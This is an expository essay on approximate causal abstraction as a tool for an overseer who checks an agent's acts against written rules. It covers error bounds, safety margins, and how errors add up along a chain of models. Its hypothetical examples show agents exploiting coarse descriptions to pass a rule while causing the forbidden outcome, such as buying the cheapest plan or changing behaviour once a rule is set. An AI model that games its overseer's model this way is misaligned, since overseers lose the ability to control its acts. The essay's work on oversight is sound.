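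The overseer still has to check two things, because the margin result covers only the translated outcome, so the charcoal burner still passes, and it holds only if the overseer predicts with the context map that achieved the minimum. Beckers and colleagues take the minimum because they think the matching of contexts plays no major role, but it can matter a lot to an overseer. Suppose the overseer's model has contexts labelled "windows open" and "windows shut", and somebody has swapped their equations. Matching open with shut undoes the swap, so the distance is zero. But an overseer who sees open windows and enters "open" gets the wrong prediction.

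### Which distance to use

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of the distance d to the modeller. One option they discuss is a weighted distance, √(w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + w₅(x₅ − x₅′)²), where each weight reflects how much that variable matters to the researcher. A researcher who doesn't care about predicting height can give it a weight of zero.

In the room without a fan, α is zero if the distance gives P no weight, because the two levels match on M. An overseer who learns that the error is zero and sees a prediction of 25 against a limit of 30 will approve the act that heats the left wall to 45.

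This doesn't contradict the margin result. Under that distance, the forbidden description (M = 25, P = 45) is at distance zero from the prediction (M = 25, P = 25), so the prediction has no margin. The overseer mistakenly measured the error with one distance and the margin with another. A small positive weight does no harm if the overseer uses it for both, since it shrinks both in proportion. A distance with a weight of exactly zero is also not a metric, because a metric must put any two different descriptions a positive distance apart, and zero error no longer implies exact abstraction.

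Using one error bound for several concepts can also waste margin. Suppose the overseer's model predicts the hottest spot to within 1 degree and energy use to within 5 kilowatt-hours. If d is the larger of the two differences, then α is 5, and the 30-degree limit seems to require a prediction of 25 or less. With a separate bound for each concept, a prediction of 29 or less is enough. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2016) bounds the error of each output separately, which gives tighter safe and unsafe sets.

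Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to making the modeller choose a metric, because the modeller would have to decide how important the high-level variables are just after inventing them. They also argue that someone who already knows what the model is for could skip the comparison and judge the actions the model recommends. Rischel and Weichwald prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a single sample reveals about which of two distributions it came from.

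Their objection carries weight for a scientist still looking for good concepts, but an overseer with a written rule has less reason to worry, because the rule already specifies which concept matters and in what units. The Jensen–Shannon distance also can't supply a margin in degrees, because it can treat small and large errors alike. If one model is certain of 30 degrees, a second that is certain of 31 and a third that is certain of 45 are both at distance 1 from it, since a single reading would settle which model is right.

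### Errors that are usually small

The worst case can make α enormous because of contexts that almost never occur. For models with probabilities over contexts, Beckers and colleagues offer two gentler measures. One is the average error over contexts, for the worst intervention. The other is the probability that the error reaches some chosen size β, again for the worst intervention. (A further variant also averages over implementations.)

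Suppose the weak fan works on 99 days out of 100. On those days the error is at most 1 degree, and on the remaining day it can reach 20. The worst-case α is 20, the average error is at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19 degrees, and the probability of an error of 2 degrees or more is at most 1%.

The probability is the most useful of these numbers for a rule. If the model predicts 28 or less every day, only an error above 2 degrees can push the hottest spot past 30, so the act breaks the rule at most 1% of the time. By Markov's inequality, the average error of 1.19 implies only that errors of 2 degrees or more happen at most about 60% of the time.

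But the 1% applies to an act chosen without looking at the context, because it is defined as how often a fixed intervention goes wrong. If one of a building's 100 heaters, picked at random each day, is faulty and overheats its corner, then each heater is faulty on 1% of days. An agent that always uses whichever heater warms up fastest may still pick the faulty one every day. With n acts to choose from, each going wrong at most a fraction p of the time, an agent that sees the context can break the rule up to np of the time. A bound on the worst-case distance holds even for such an agent.

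Averaging error over interventions raises a similar problem. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that inferences from abstractions learned from data are always approximate. Its error measure combines errors over environments and over interventions, weighting the interventions by a probability distribution. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also uses a distribution over interventions, and proves that, under regularity conditions, its bound on the error shrinks linearly as training reduces the learning objective. This helps with prediction, but compliance depends on which interventions the agent chooses, and it may favour an act that was rare in training. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon distance and taking the worst case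 over interventions.

### How errors grow along a chain

When some steps in a chain of translations, such as from pixels to objects to harms, are approximate, the total error depends on where in the chain the errors occur.

If someone replaces an exact high-level model with a simpler one that is off by at most α, the total error is at most α. The approximation can also come before the abstraction, as when a physicist treats the collisions between gas particles as frictionless and then summarises the particles' energies as a temperature. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the low-level approximation is off by at most α, the total error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the difference between the true low-level outcome and the approximate one.

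This k can be harmless or ruinous:

- For the average of L and R, k is at most 1. If neither reading is off by more than 0.1 degrees, neither is the average.
- If τ also converts the average to Fahrenheit, k is 1.8.
- If a concept adds up a million pixel values, each off by 0.001, the total can be off by 1,000, so k is a million.
- If a concept has a threshold, k can be as large as you like. Readings of 30.00 and 30.01 are almost the same, but one counts as "safe" and the other as "burning".

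The last case is common because rules often contain thresholds. An overseer can avoid it by keeping the hottest spot's temperature as a number and comparing it with the limit only at the end.

Suppose both links are approximate, with worst-case error α₁ in the lower link and α₂ in the upper one. If the upper link covers every act that the lower link passes to it, the triangle inequality bounds the total error by kα₁ + α₂, where k is the largest factor by which the upper translation stretches distances. Rischel and Weichwald likewise note that errors based on a metric can simply be added only if the translations don't stretch distances.

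Under some popular measures, the total error from successive simplifications can exceed the sum of the errors from each step. In their example, two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, control a temperature that also runs from 1 to 100. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When both air conditioners are set to 100, ignoring one gives an error of 0.22, and then ignoring the other gives a further 0.39. These sum to 0.61, but the total error is 1.52. At these settings, the detailed model puts the temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the simplest model in only 0.01%. An overseer who relied on the simplest model to apply the rule "keep the temperature at 1" would expect almost no violations and get them more than a third of the time. The gap has no upper limit, since they can construct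 chains in which the error at each step is as small as you like and the total is as large as you like. Under the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37. They prove that the total under this distance never exceeds the sum of the steps.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* mainly benchmarks error measures, but it also proves a similar result for average errors. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This suits rules because breaking a rule is an event. If the model gives an act a 1% probability of violating the rule, and the total variation error for that act is 2%, the true probability is at most 3%.

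For the chain from pixels to objects to harms, the proof compares three distributions over harms for each act:

- P, the prediction of the harm model
- Q, the prediction of the object model, translated into harms
- R, the outcome in the pixel model, translated into harms

The distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. The distance from P to Q is the error of the upper link. Translating two distributions with the same map can't make them easier to tell apart, so the distance from Q to R is at most the error of the lower link. Averaging over acts gives

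error(pixels → harms) ≤ error(pixels → objects) + error(objects → harms)

The averaging works only under a compatibility assumption. Roughly, the acts used to measure the lower link must occur with the same frequencies as when someone carries out the upper link's acts at the object level. Uniform sampling at every level satisfies this assumption if every high-level value has the same number of low-level versions.

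Average errors for real concepts can rarely be added safely, because a model's error often varies between kinds of acts. Suppose the object model has an error of 0.5 on acts involving knives and none on other acts, and 2% of its test acts involve knives. Its average error is 0.01. Suppose the harm model, tested only on knife acts, also has an average error of 0.01. Adding the two averages gives 0.02, but the combined error on knife acts can reach 0.51. This problem especially affects rules about harm, since they mostly concern acts that are rare in ordinary data.

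The detailed model may also be wrong about the room, and the abstraction error doesn't include this because it only compares the two models. Rischel and Weichwald propose measuring the detailed model's error with a game. One player picks an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out and measure the result or to sample a result from the model. The other player sees the intervention and the result, and gives a probability that the result is real. A model has a larger error if an ideal guesser can tell its results from real ones more accurately. They argue that an overseer who has measured the detailed model's error this way can add the abstraction error to it and so bound the simpler model's error without new experiments.

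### The same margin in control theory

Control engineers have long checked complicated machines by checking simpler models of them. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, compare a detailed system with a simpler one that accepts the same commands and produces the same kind of observations, such as positions. An approximate simulation relation with precision δ pairs states of the two systems so that:

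1. The observations in paired states differ by at most δ.
2. Whatever move the detailed system makes from a paired state, the simpler system has a move under the same command that leads to another pair.

If every starting state of the detailed system has a partner among the starting states of the simpler one, the simpler system can follow the detailed one indefinitely, staying within δ of it. Every state the detailed system can reach is therefore within δ of a state the simpler system can reach. To check safety, engineers enlarge the unsafe set by δ and verify that the simpler system stays outside the enlarged set. This is the earlier margin result with δ in place of α. Chaining relations with precisions δ and δ′ gives a relation with precision δ + δ′.

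Simulation relations cover whole histories, whereas d_τ compares outcomes one intervention at a time. But they assume that both systems already share a vocabulary of commands and observations, so the engineer needs no τ or ω to translate between them. An overseer would have to supply that translation before using the method.

Engineers also use the margin to design controllers. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) builds a controller for the simpler system under a safety rule tightened by ε, and proves that the corresponding controller for the real system obeys the original rule. It also compares the result with controllers for a rule tightened by 2ε. The 2 comes from the triangle inequality. If an act's true outcome is more than 2α from everything forbidden, its predicted outcome is more than α away, so the overseer approves it. The margin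 can therefore block acceptable acts only when they end up within 2α of the limit. With the weak fan, the overseer never blocks an act that leaves the hottest spot at 28 or below.

The margin a rule needs can depend on how the agent behaves. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies a policy that learns on a simplified model and sends commands to a lower-level controller, which follows them imperfectly. The paper bounds the probability that the full system stays safe up to a fixed time. This guarantee depends on how well the controller tracks its commands and how aggressively the policy changes them. A designer can make up for a weak guarantee by training under a stricter limit. But an overseer who measured the tracking error while the agent was acting gently can't assume the same error once the agent starts making sudden changes.

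*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works out the margin for a safety score φ that a system computes from a compressed representation of its state. The score is meant to stay above zero, and the controller limits how fast it can fall:

dφ/dt ≥ −rφ − Lγ

Here r is a rate the designer chooses, γ is the error in the model of how the representation changes, and L is the steepest rate at which the score varies with the representation. L plays the same role as k above. If γ is zero, a score that starts above zero stays there. Otherwise it can fall as far as −Lγ/r, where the right-hand side reaches zero. With L = 2, γ = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the designer needs a margin of 0.2. The paper adds a second penalty, which depends on how widely states can differ while sharing the same representation. A more accurate model of the representation would reduce γ but not those differences.

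## Acts that share a description but differ in effect

The overseer's model can't distinguish two acts that its concepts describe in the same way, however accurate it is. If the acts have different effects, the model's single prediction for both is wrong for at least one of them. The rule treats them alike, so the agent is free to choose either.

### One cholesterol level, two risks

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines work through the cholesterol problem with invented numbers. LDL, the harmful kind, and HDL, the protective kind, can each be low or high. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high.

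| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

About 48% of this population develops heart disease. A drug that brings total cholesterol to medium by making HDL high and LDL low cuts the risk to 10%. A drug that makes HDL low and LDL high also brings total cholesterol to medium, but raises the risk to 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when, as here, setting its value doesn't settle the underlying causes. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, 61% develop heart disease, so past records don't predict the risk under either drug.

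They list four possible answers to the question of what setting total cholesterol to medium does: the whole range of effects, an average of the effects based on some prior probabilities, "can't tell", or a single effect, such as 10%, with no mention that others are possible. They call the last answer misleading, and a randomised trial gives this kind of answer. The trial correctly measures the effect of the drug that the doctors used, but its results don't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might do the opposite. An overseer who tests a rule by experiment has the same problem if the experimenters and the agent carry out the permitted act in different ways.

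In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10% when total cholesterol is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, no matter which kind is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also affects another disease, whose risk is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high, so the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium is still ambiguous for that disease. The overseer can use "total cholesterol" in a rule about heart disease but not in a rule about the other disease.

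The overseer can also use the other disease to detect that a concept is ambiguous. In the first version, among people with medium cholesterol, 36% of those with the HDL-related disease develop heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. That disease is a sign of high HDL, and HDL still helps predict heart disease after total cholesterol is known. In the second version, both figures are 30%. Spirtes and Scheines show that an analyst can sometimes use such patterns to conclude that an effect is definite, even while allowing for ambiguous manipulations.

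This requires the researchers to relax a standard assumption of causal inference, that variables look independent in the data only when the structure of the causal graph makes them independent. A definite effect of total cholesterol breaks this assumption because it requires two different combinations of HDL and LDL to carry exactly the same risk, which would be a numerical coincidence. The researchers had no general method that was both reliable and informative when manipulations may be ambiguous. The warning also appears only if the data include a variable that reveals how each person came to have medium cholesterol.

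### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim give a formal version of the requirement that total cholesterol fails. Let v₁ and v₂ be two complete settings of the low-level variables. For each concept's group of variables C, let f_C(v, u) be the values that the low-level equations give that group when the variables are set to v in context u, and let τ_C be the part of the translation map that computes the concept. The abstract invariance condition is:

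if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ_C(f_C(v₁, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v₂, u)) for every group C and every context u

Two low-level values may share a description only if their effects also share one. In the two-heater room, the settings L = R = 25 and L = 45, R = 5 both translate to M = 25, but the hottest spot is at 25 under the first setting and 45 under the second. "Room temperature" therefore fails the condition.

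Their main example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. The chance that a claim succeeds depends only on the plan, while the companies differ in how often they provide each one:

| Plan | Price | Company 1 | Company 2 | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 40% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 40% | 0.1 |
| 3 | Expensive | 50% | 50% | 0.9 |

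A data scientist replaces the three plans with two concepts, "cheap" and "expensive". "Buy a cheap plan" then covers two acts, one that leads to approval 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time.

The condition must hold in every context, so equal success rates are not enough to satisfy it. Plans 1 and 3 both have an approval rate of 0.9, but the model makes a separate random draw for each plan to decide whether a given claim would succeed. If these draws are independent, 18% of claims would succeed under one plan and fail under the other. Merging the two plans would therefore be harmless for a rule about approval rates, but not for a rule about claims that would otherwise have succeeded.

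Xia and Bareinboim note that people who use abstractions generally assume this condition, and that it is hard to verify because the true low-level model is rarely available. They expect it to fail when someone compresses data without considering effects. For example, a program that reduces an image to a few numbers discards most of the image's details, and the condition fails if any discarded detail changes a later concept.

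### Averaging over the usual implementations

When the condition fails, a projected abstraction gives each high-level act a definite effect by treating the lost detail as chance. For the insurance plans, the construction works as follows:

1. Split the choice of plan into a visible part, cheap or expensive, and a hidden part, which cheap plan it is.
2. Give the hidden part the probabilities it normally has at that company.
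3. Let approval depend on both parts.

At company 1, 40% of customers have plan 1 and 10% have plan 2, so a cheap plan is plan 1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A cheap plan's chance of approval there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2 the mix is reversed, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The act has a definite effect at each company, but the effect differs between them. Xia and Bareinboim give an overall figure of 0.596, which weights the companies 70 to 30, but their stated model makes the companies equally likely, which gives 0.5.

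A high-level model built this way provably agrees with the low-level model on every question it can express about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But in the proof, "buy a cheap plan" means drawing a cheap plan at random in the company's usual proportions. Fixing the concept "cheap" in the high-level model therefore corresponds to a random choice in the low-level model.

The construction also adds an arrow from company to approval in the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the projected model, the company still affects approval after we fix the plan as "cheap", because it determines which cheap plan is likely.

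Their first image experiment tests whether such arrows matter. A digit from 0 to 9 influences a coloured picture of it, and the picture influences a colour label. The high-level model records only whether the picture is light or dark. They trained one model on the full pictures, one on the light-or-dark concept without the extra arrow, and one on that concept with the arrow. The model without the arrow never learned the right answer. The other two made smaller errors with more data, and the one with the arrow was more accurate than the full-picture model.

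The second experiment generates pictures whose digit and colour are correlated, so that most 0s are red and most 5s are cyan. A good model should produce three kinds of picture:

- When asked for pictures that happen to show a 0, it should produce red 0s.
- When someone sets the digit to 0, it should produce 0s of every colour.
- When asked what pictures of a 5 would have looked like with the digit set to 0, it should produce cyan 0s.

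A non-causal model handled only the first request. An earlier causal method handled all three fairly well with a 16-number representation of each picture, but failed to generate proper pictures when the experimenters reduced the representation to a single bit. A projected model handled all three with a single bit because it sampled the missing detail from the probabilities it had learned.

These results are good evidence that averaging can replace lost detail when that detail varies as it did in the training data. Averaging also answers the data scientist's question about what happens to ordinary customers who buy cheap plans. But the definition of a projected abstraction doesn't specify the weights. Giving both cheap plans equal weight would make the chance of approval 0.5 at both companies, so someone has to decide what "buy a cheap plan" normally means.

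### An agent that chooses its means

Suppose the overseer tells an agent to buy a cheap plan only if its claims have at least a 70% chance of approval. The projected model predicts 74% at company 1, so the purchase complies. But the agent is also trying to save money, so it always buys plan 2, which costs a dollar less than plan 1, and only 10% of claims succeed. The 74% figure was correct for customers who choose between the plans as they always have, which the agent does not do.

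Beckers and colleagues describe assumptions about implementations with an intervention distribution. For each high-level act j, it gives the probability Pr(i | j) that someone carries out j through the low-level act i. Every implementation of j gets a positive probability, and every other act gets zero. The expected error of j is then

Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) · d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

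The formula averages the abstraction error over contexts u and implementations i. Their measure is the largest expected error over all high-level acts, using the matching of contexts that makes this largest error as small as possible. They introduced it because a modeller often knows only the high-level act but has some idea of how it is implemented.

A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how far this measure can mislead an overseer whose agent has other habits. Let q(i | j) be the probability that the overseer assumed and p(i | j) the frequency with which the agent really uses i. Let e(i) be the error of i averaged over contexts, which is never negative. Suppose the agent uses no implementation more than k times as often as the overseer assumed, so p(i | j) ≤ k·q(i | j) for every i. Then

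Σ_i p(i | j) e(i) ≤ k · Σ_i q(i | j) e(i)

The left side is the expected error with the agent in charge, and the right side is k times the expected error the overseer calculated. The inequality holds for every high-level act, so it also holds for the one with the largest error. If e(i) is the probability that i leads to a violation of the rule, the same argument shows that violations are at most k times as common as the overseer expected.

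In the two-heater room, suppose the overseer assumes that the fan is on in 99% of cases and keeps the halves equal. In the other 1% the fan is off, one half is at 45 degrees and the other is at 5, and the overseer's prediction for the hottest spot is off by 20. The expected error is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 degrees. The agent can change it by switching the fan off more often:

| Cases with the fan off | k | Expected error in degrees |
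|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 |

Here the error reaches the bound in every row because one implementation produces all of the error. In other cases the bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose there is no fan and the heaters move in steps of one degree. There are 41 ways to bring the average to 25, from L = 5, R = 45 to L = 45, R = 5. If the overseer considers them equally likely, the expected error is about 10.2 degrees. An agent that always chooses L = 45 has k = 41, so the bound is 420 degrees. The actual error is only 20 degrees, so the worst-case error is a more useful limit in this case.

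The most dangerous implementations may be the ones the overseer considers least likely. If the overseer expects an act once in a million cases, an agent that always chooses it has k = 1,000,000. An implementation that nobody listed has no assumed probability, so no value of k covers it. To use the bound, overseers therefore need a complete list of implementations and a way to limit how strongly the agent favours any of them.

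Designers can impose such a limit by having the agent sample implementations from the overseer's assumed distribution and choose at random among the tenth it ranks highest. No implementation can then become more than ten times as common as the overseer assumed, so k is at most 10. Alignment researchers call such an agent a quantilizer. In the room with the fan, it would switch the fan off in at most 10% of cases, for an expected error of at most 2 degrees. The limit also keeps the agent from relying on an excellent implementation that people rarely use. Designers can impose it only if they can sample from the assumed distribution.

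### Preparing for unfavourable cases

An overseer can instead judge each description by its worst implementation, using the worst-case error from the previous section. "Buy a cheap plan" then has an approval rate of 0.1, and "set room temperature to 25" allows a hottest spot of 45. The overseer doesn't need to guess the agent's habits, but the rule forbids plan 1, which works as well as the expensive plan. The overseer could also add the missing detail to the rule, such as by permitting plan 1 by name or requiring the fan to be on. This works only when the overseer knows which detail matters and can check it.

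*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* presents DiRoCA, a method that learns a translation map between levels from data and protects it against limited changes in the environment, meaning the probabilities of different contexts. DiRoCA estimates the environment at each level and considers every environment within a chosen distance of that estimate. During training, an adversary shifts the data within this range to make the abstraction error as large as possible, and the learner adjusts the map to reduce the error.

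For a linear translation map T, the paper proves a bound on the expected squared error under the worst permitted shift:

worst expected error ≤ average over interventions of (r_H + z + r_L‖T‖)²

Here z is the error before any shift, r_L and r_H are the largest permitted shifts at the low and high levels, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map stretches a difference. A map that amplifies small low-level changes therefore has a weaker guarantee, even if it fits the original data perfectly.

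In two tests, the experimenters added strong noise to every sample. One test used data from battery manufacturing and the other used coloured digits. These are the average errors, where lower is better:

| Method | Battery data | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| DiRoCA with the best-performing radius | 268 | 48 |
| DiRoCA with a radius set by theory | 297 | 215 |
| The same approach with no allowance for shifts | 320 | 22,201 |
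| The best of the other methods | 357 | 471 |

The improvement on the coloured digits is large. On the battery data it is small compared with the variation in the results, which had standard deviations of roughly 140 to 170 for DiRoCA and the version with no allowance for shifts. The results for the best-performing radius are also optimistic, because someone applying the method to a new problem doesn't know which radius will work best.

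In the linear simulations with little or no added noise, the method that ignored shifts was slightly more accurate than DiRoCA, the robust method. In a nonlinear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, DiRoCA was better even without added noise, which the paper attributes to the other method fitting its training environment too closely.

DiRoCA still only averages over interventions, to keep the computation practical. The map can therefore be reliable in unusual weather but fail when the agent always switches the fan off. The paper's general definition of error also allows taking the worst case over interventions, but its experiments don't test that version.

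### Choosing the best act from a coarse model

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several acts, sees a reward, and tries to find the act with the highest average reward. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) link a detailed bandit problem to a coarser one through a causal abstraction in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*. They show that the best act in the detailed problem need not correspond to the best act in the coarser one, even when the abstraction is exact. An overseer who picks the best coarse act may therefore pick one whose every implementation is worse than the best detailed act.

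Suppose that every outcome is bad, fair or good. The detailed model scores these 0, 1 and 10, while the overseer's model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Act A always leads to a fair outcome. Act B leads to a good outcome 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. Both models give the same probabilities for each act's outcomes and rank the outcomes in the same order. But B has the higher average score in the detailed model, 2 against 1, while A has the higher average in the overseer's model, 1 against 0.4.

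Zennaro and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out. Let e be the largest error in the predicted rewards and s the largest change that translation itself makes to the rewards, both measured as distances between probability distributions. An act's average reward then differs between the two models by at most e + s. Translation can lower the best act's average by that much and raise another act's by as much, so the best act stays best if e + s is at most half the gap between its average reward and that of the next best act.

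A learner that copies the best low-level act into the coarse problem keeps losing reward however long it runs if that act does not translate to the best high-level one. The paper's other methods transfer the whole history of choices or the estimated rewards. In a test based on online advertising data from Adobe, the methods did better than a standard algorithm that started from scratch in the coarse problem. They depended on a suitable translation, and in other simulations an unsuitable one made a learner do worse than starting from scratch.

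Overseers more often need to go the other way, from a coarse plan to a detailed act. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, show how to do this without trusting the coarse model's favourite. They prove that the description of the best low-level act scores at most 2(e + s) below the best high-level act. The proof has three steps:

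1. In the coarse model, the description of the best low-level act scores at least as much as the act itself, minus (e + s).
2. Any implementation of the best high-level act scores at least as much in the detailed model as that high-level act does in the coarse one, minus (e + s).
3. The best low-level act scores at least as much as that implementation, so the two losses add up to at most 2(e + s).

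The algorithm tries every high-level act in a simulator that needs little compute and discards those that score more than a chosen amount below the best. It then tests each implementation of the remaining acts in a detailed simulator and scores it separately, so a good average for a description can't conceal a bad implementation.

Dyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated epidemic, where the learner chose one region to lock down to minimise infections. The coarse simulator merged the regions into larger communities and used longer time steps. With 20 trials in the coarse simulator and 100 in the detailed one, the algorithm lost less reward than a standard method that used only the detailed simulator, provided it discarded enough of the poor communities. The test was easy because the best region belonged to the community that looked best in the coarse simulator. The guarantee also requires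 knowing e + s, which they admit may be unrealistic.

An overseer could use the same two steps for a rule, first using a coarse model to narrow down the descriptions and then checking the remaining implementations in detail. The checks would have to measure harm as well as reward, because searching for the highest reward does not rule out harmful implementations.

### Policies, and rules that change them

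So far, an agent's act has set variables to fixed values. But most agents follow a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, such as "heat whichever half is colder". In a causal model, a policy is a soft, or conditional, intervention. It replaces a variable's equation with a new equation rather than a fixed value, and the new equation can depend on the context and include chance. Choosing a cheap plan at random, with probabilities that depend on the company, is also a soft intervention.

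An agent's average error depends on when it uses each implementation, as well as how often. If switching the fan off does no harm on mild days but causes an error of 20 degrees on cold days, which make up 5% of the year, an agent that switches it off on a random 5% of days has an average error of 0.05 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.05 degrees. An agent that switches it off only on cold days does so equally often, but its average error is 0.05 × 20 = 1 degree. The k-fold bound still works if the limit on the agent's preferences holds in each context separately. If the overseer assumed that the fan would be off on 5% of cold days, the second agent has k = 20, which correctly allows for the larger error.

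A new rule can also change the agent's policy, which the overseer relied on to justify the rule. Suppose an agent dries laundry in the room and has always heated both halves to 35 degrees. The overseer sees from its records that the halves were always equal and concludes that P = M. The overseer then bans room temperatures above 25 to keep the hottest spot at 25 or below. The agent moves the laundry to the left half, heats that half to 45 and lets the other fall to 5. The records were accurate, but only for the agent's behavior before the rule.

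*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses models that can represent this reaction. In a mechanised causal model, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variables have their own equations, so one mechanism can respond to another. In the laundry example, the heater settings are ordinary variables, the agent's policy is their mechanism, and the rule changes another mechanism to which the policy responds. Fixing the value of a mechanism variable can amount to a soft intervention on its ordinary variable.

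Mechanisms may influence each other in a circle, as when two agents each choose the best reply to the other's policy. The equations can then have several solutions, or none. In a mechanised abstraction, the two levels must agree on the whole set of possible outcome distributions:

translated outcome distributions after a low-level change to mechanisms = high-level outcome distributions after the corresponding change

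To meet this requirement, the high-level model must match the effects of fixed heater settings and also predict what the agent will do once somebody changes its incentives.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a high-level policy can't react to other mechanisms if three conditions hold. None of the low-level mechanisms behind the decision responds to any other mechanism, the abstraction allows every high-level mechanism setting, and the abstraction keeps the decision's direct causes distinct. For example, a heater that follows a fixed program won't find a new way to dry laundry when the overseer announces a rule. An overseer therefore has more reason to rely on the past records of fixed machinery than on those of an agent that adapts.

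An overseer who reviews the parts of a system one at a time can miss how the whole system reacts. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions to get a high reward prediction from the critic, and the critic aims to predict the reward accurately, so neither directly seeks the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, a valid high-level model treats the pair as one agent that maximises reward. A standard test of incentives suggests that neither part has a reason to manipulate the state of the world that produces the reward, although the pair does.

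They also tested how well a model of whole countries predicts the pollution level that each country's vote produces. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on pollution levels, and taxes or advocacy change how much individuals want to pollute. The high-level model treats each country as a single agent. This table compares its average error with that of a baseline that ignores the changes in preferences:

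| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, where voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator, where one citizen drawn by chance decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as one agent works well under the first two systems but is worse than useless under the third, probably because the pollution level there depends on which citizen is drawn, and a single set of national preferences can't capture that. Even the two good results are averages over a fixed distribution of changes in preferences. A lobbyist who chooses which citizens to persuade could make the errors larger. If the lobbyist makes no pattern of persuasion more than k times as likely as it was in the simulation, the average error can grow by at most a factor of k.

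## Deciding which real act counts as which modelled intervention

Every bound so far assumes that we know which modelled intervention a real act carries out. The recipe that derives the intervention map from τ doesn't settle this, because it starts from an intervention on the detailed model, such as "set L to 45". An agent, however, turns a dial, opens a vent or wheels in a stove. Somebody still has to decide whether that act counts as setting L to 45, and whether it sets anything else.

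In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald point out that an even more detailed model can't solve this problem, because the same question arises about interventions on that model, and so on without end. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where a researcher can overwrite an activation directly and the program determines what depends on it. Rooms, hospitals and economies usually have no bottom level that settles the question in this way.

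### Omar and Sofia

Their paper begins with a dialogue about two quantities, A and B. Sofia claims that A causes B. Left alone, A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Effects don't affect their causes, so her model predicts that forcing B to 5 will leave A varying as before. Omar does something that brings B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia can defend her model against this apparent refutation by answering that Omar evidently changed A too, so he didn't intervene on B only.

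She may be right, but if her only evidence is that A changed, no experiment could count against her model. A rule such as "do not change B" has the same problem, because the overseer and the agent both need a way to tell which acts change B and which change only B.

The paper's framework separates the things that the two of them run together:

- the acts available, including leaving the system alone
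- the low-level features, with their probabilities under each act
- a representation, meaning the concepts that a map like τ computes from those features
- a causal model of the concepts that fits the data from the undisturbed system
- an interpretation, which assigns to each act the modelled interventions it counts as (one, several or none)

A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are right whenever an act counts, under that interpretation, as one of the model's interventions. Validity therefore depends on both the model and the interpretation, and a failed prediction doesn't show which of the two is wrong. People usually leave the interpretation unstated. For example, "the patient had cataract surgery" covers operations by different surgeons, at different times of day and with different equipment, and somebody has decided to count them all as the same intervention.

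### The circular interpretation

One tempting interpretation uses the mathematical definition of an intervention. Omar's act counts as "set B to 5" if B is 5, every other variable still depends on its causes as the model describes, and there are no dependences that the model's arrows rule out. Together these conditions make the probability of every outcome equal to the model's prediction, so an act counts as an intervention if and only if its results match the prediction.

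Under this interpretation, every model that fits the data from the undisturbed system passes every experiment. Sofia's model passes, and so does a rival model in which B causes A, if it fits the same data. This conflicts with how researchers usually think of causal graphs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) says that a missing arrow is commonly read as a prediction about every randomised trial, which a trial could refute. A trial can refute the prediction only if people agree beforehand on what counts as a trial of that treatment.

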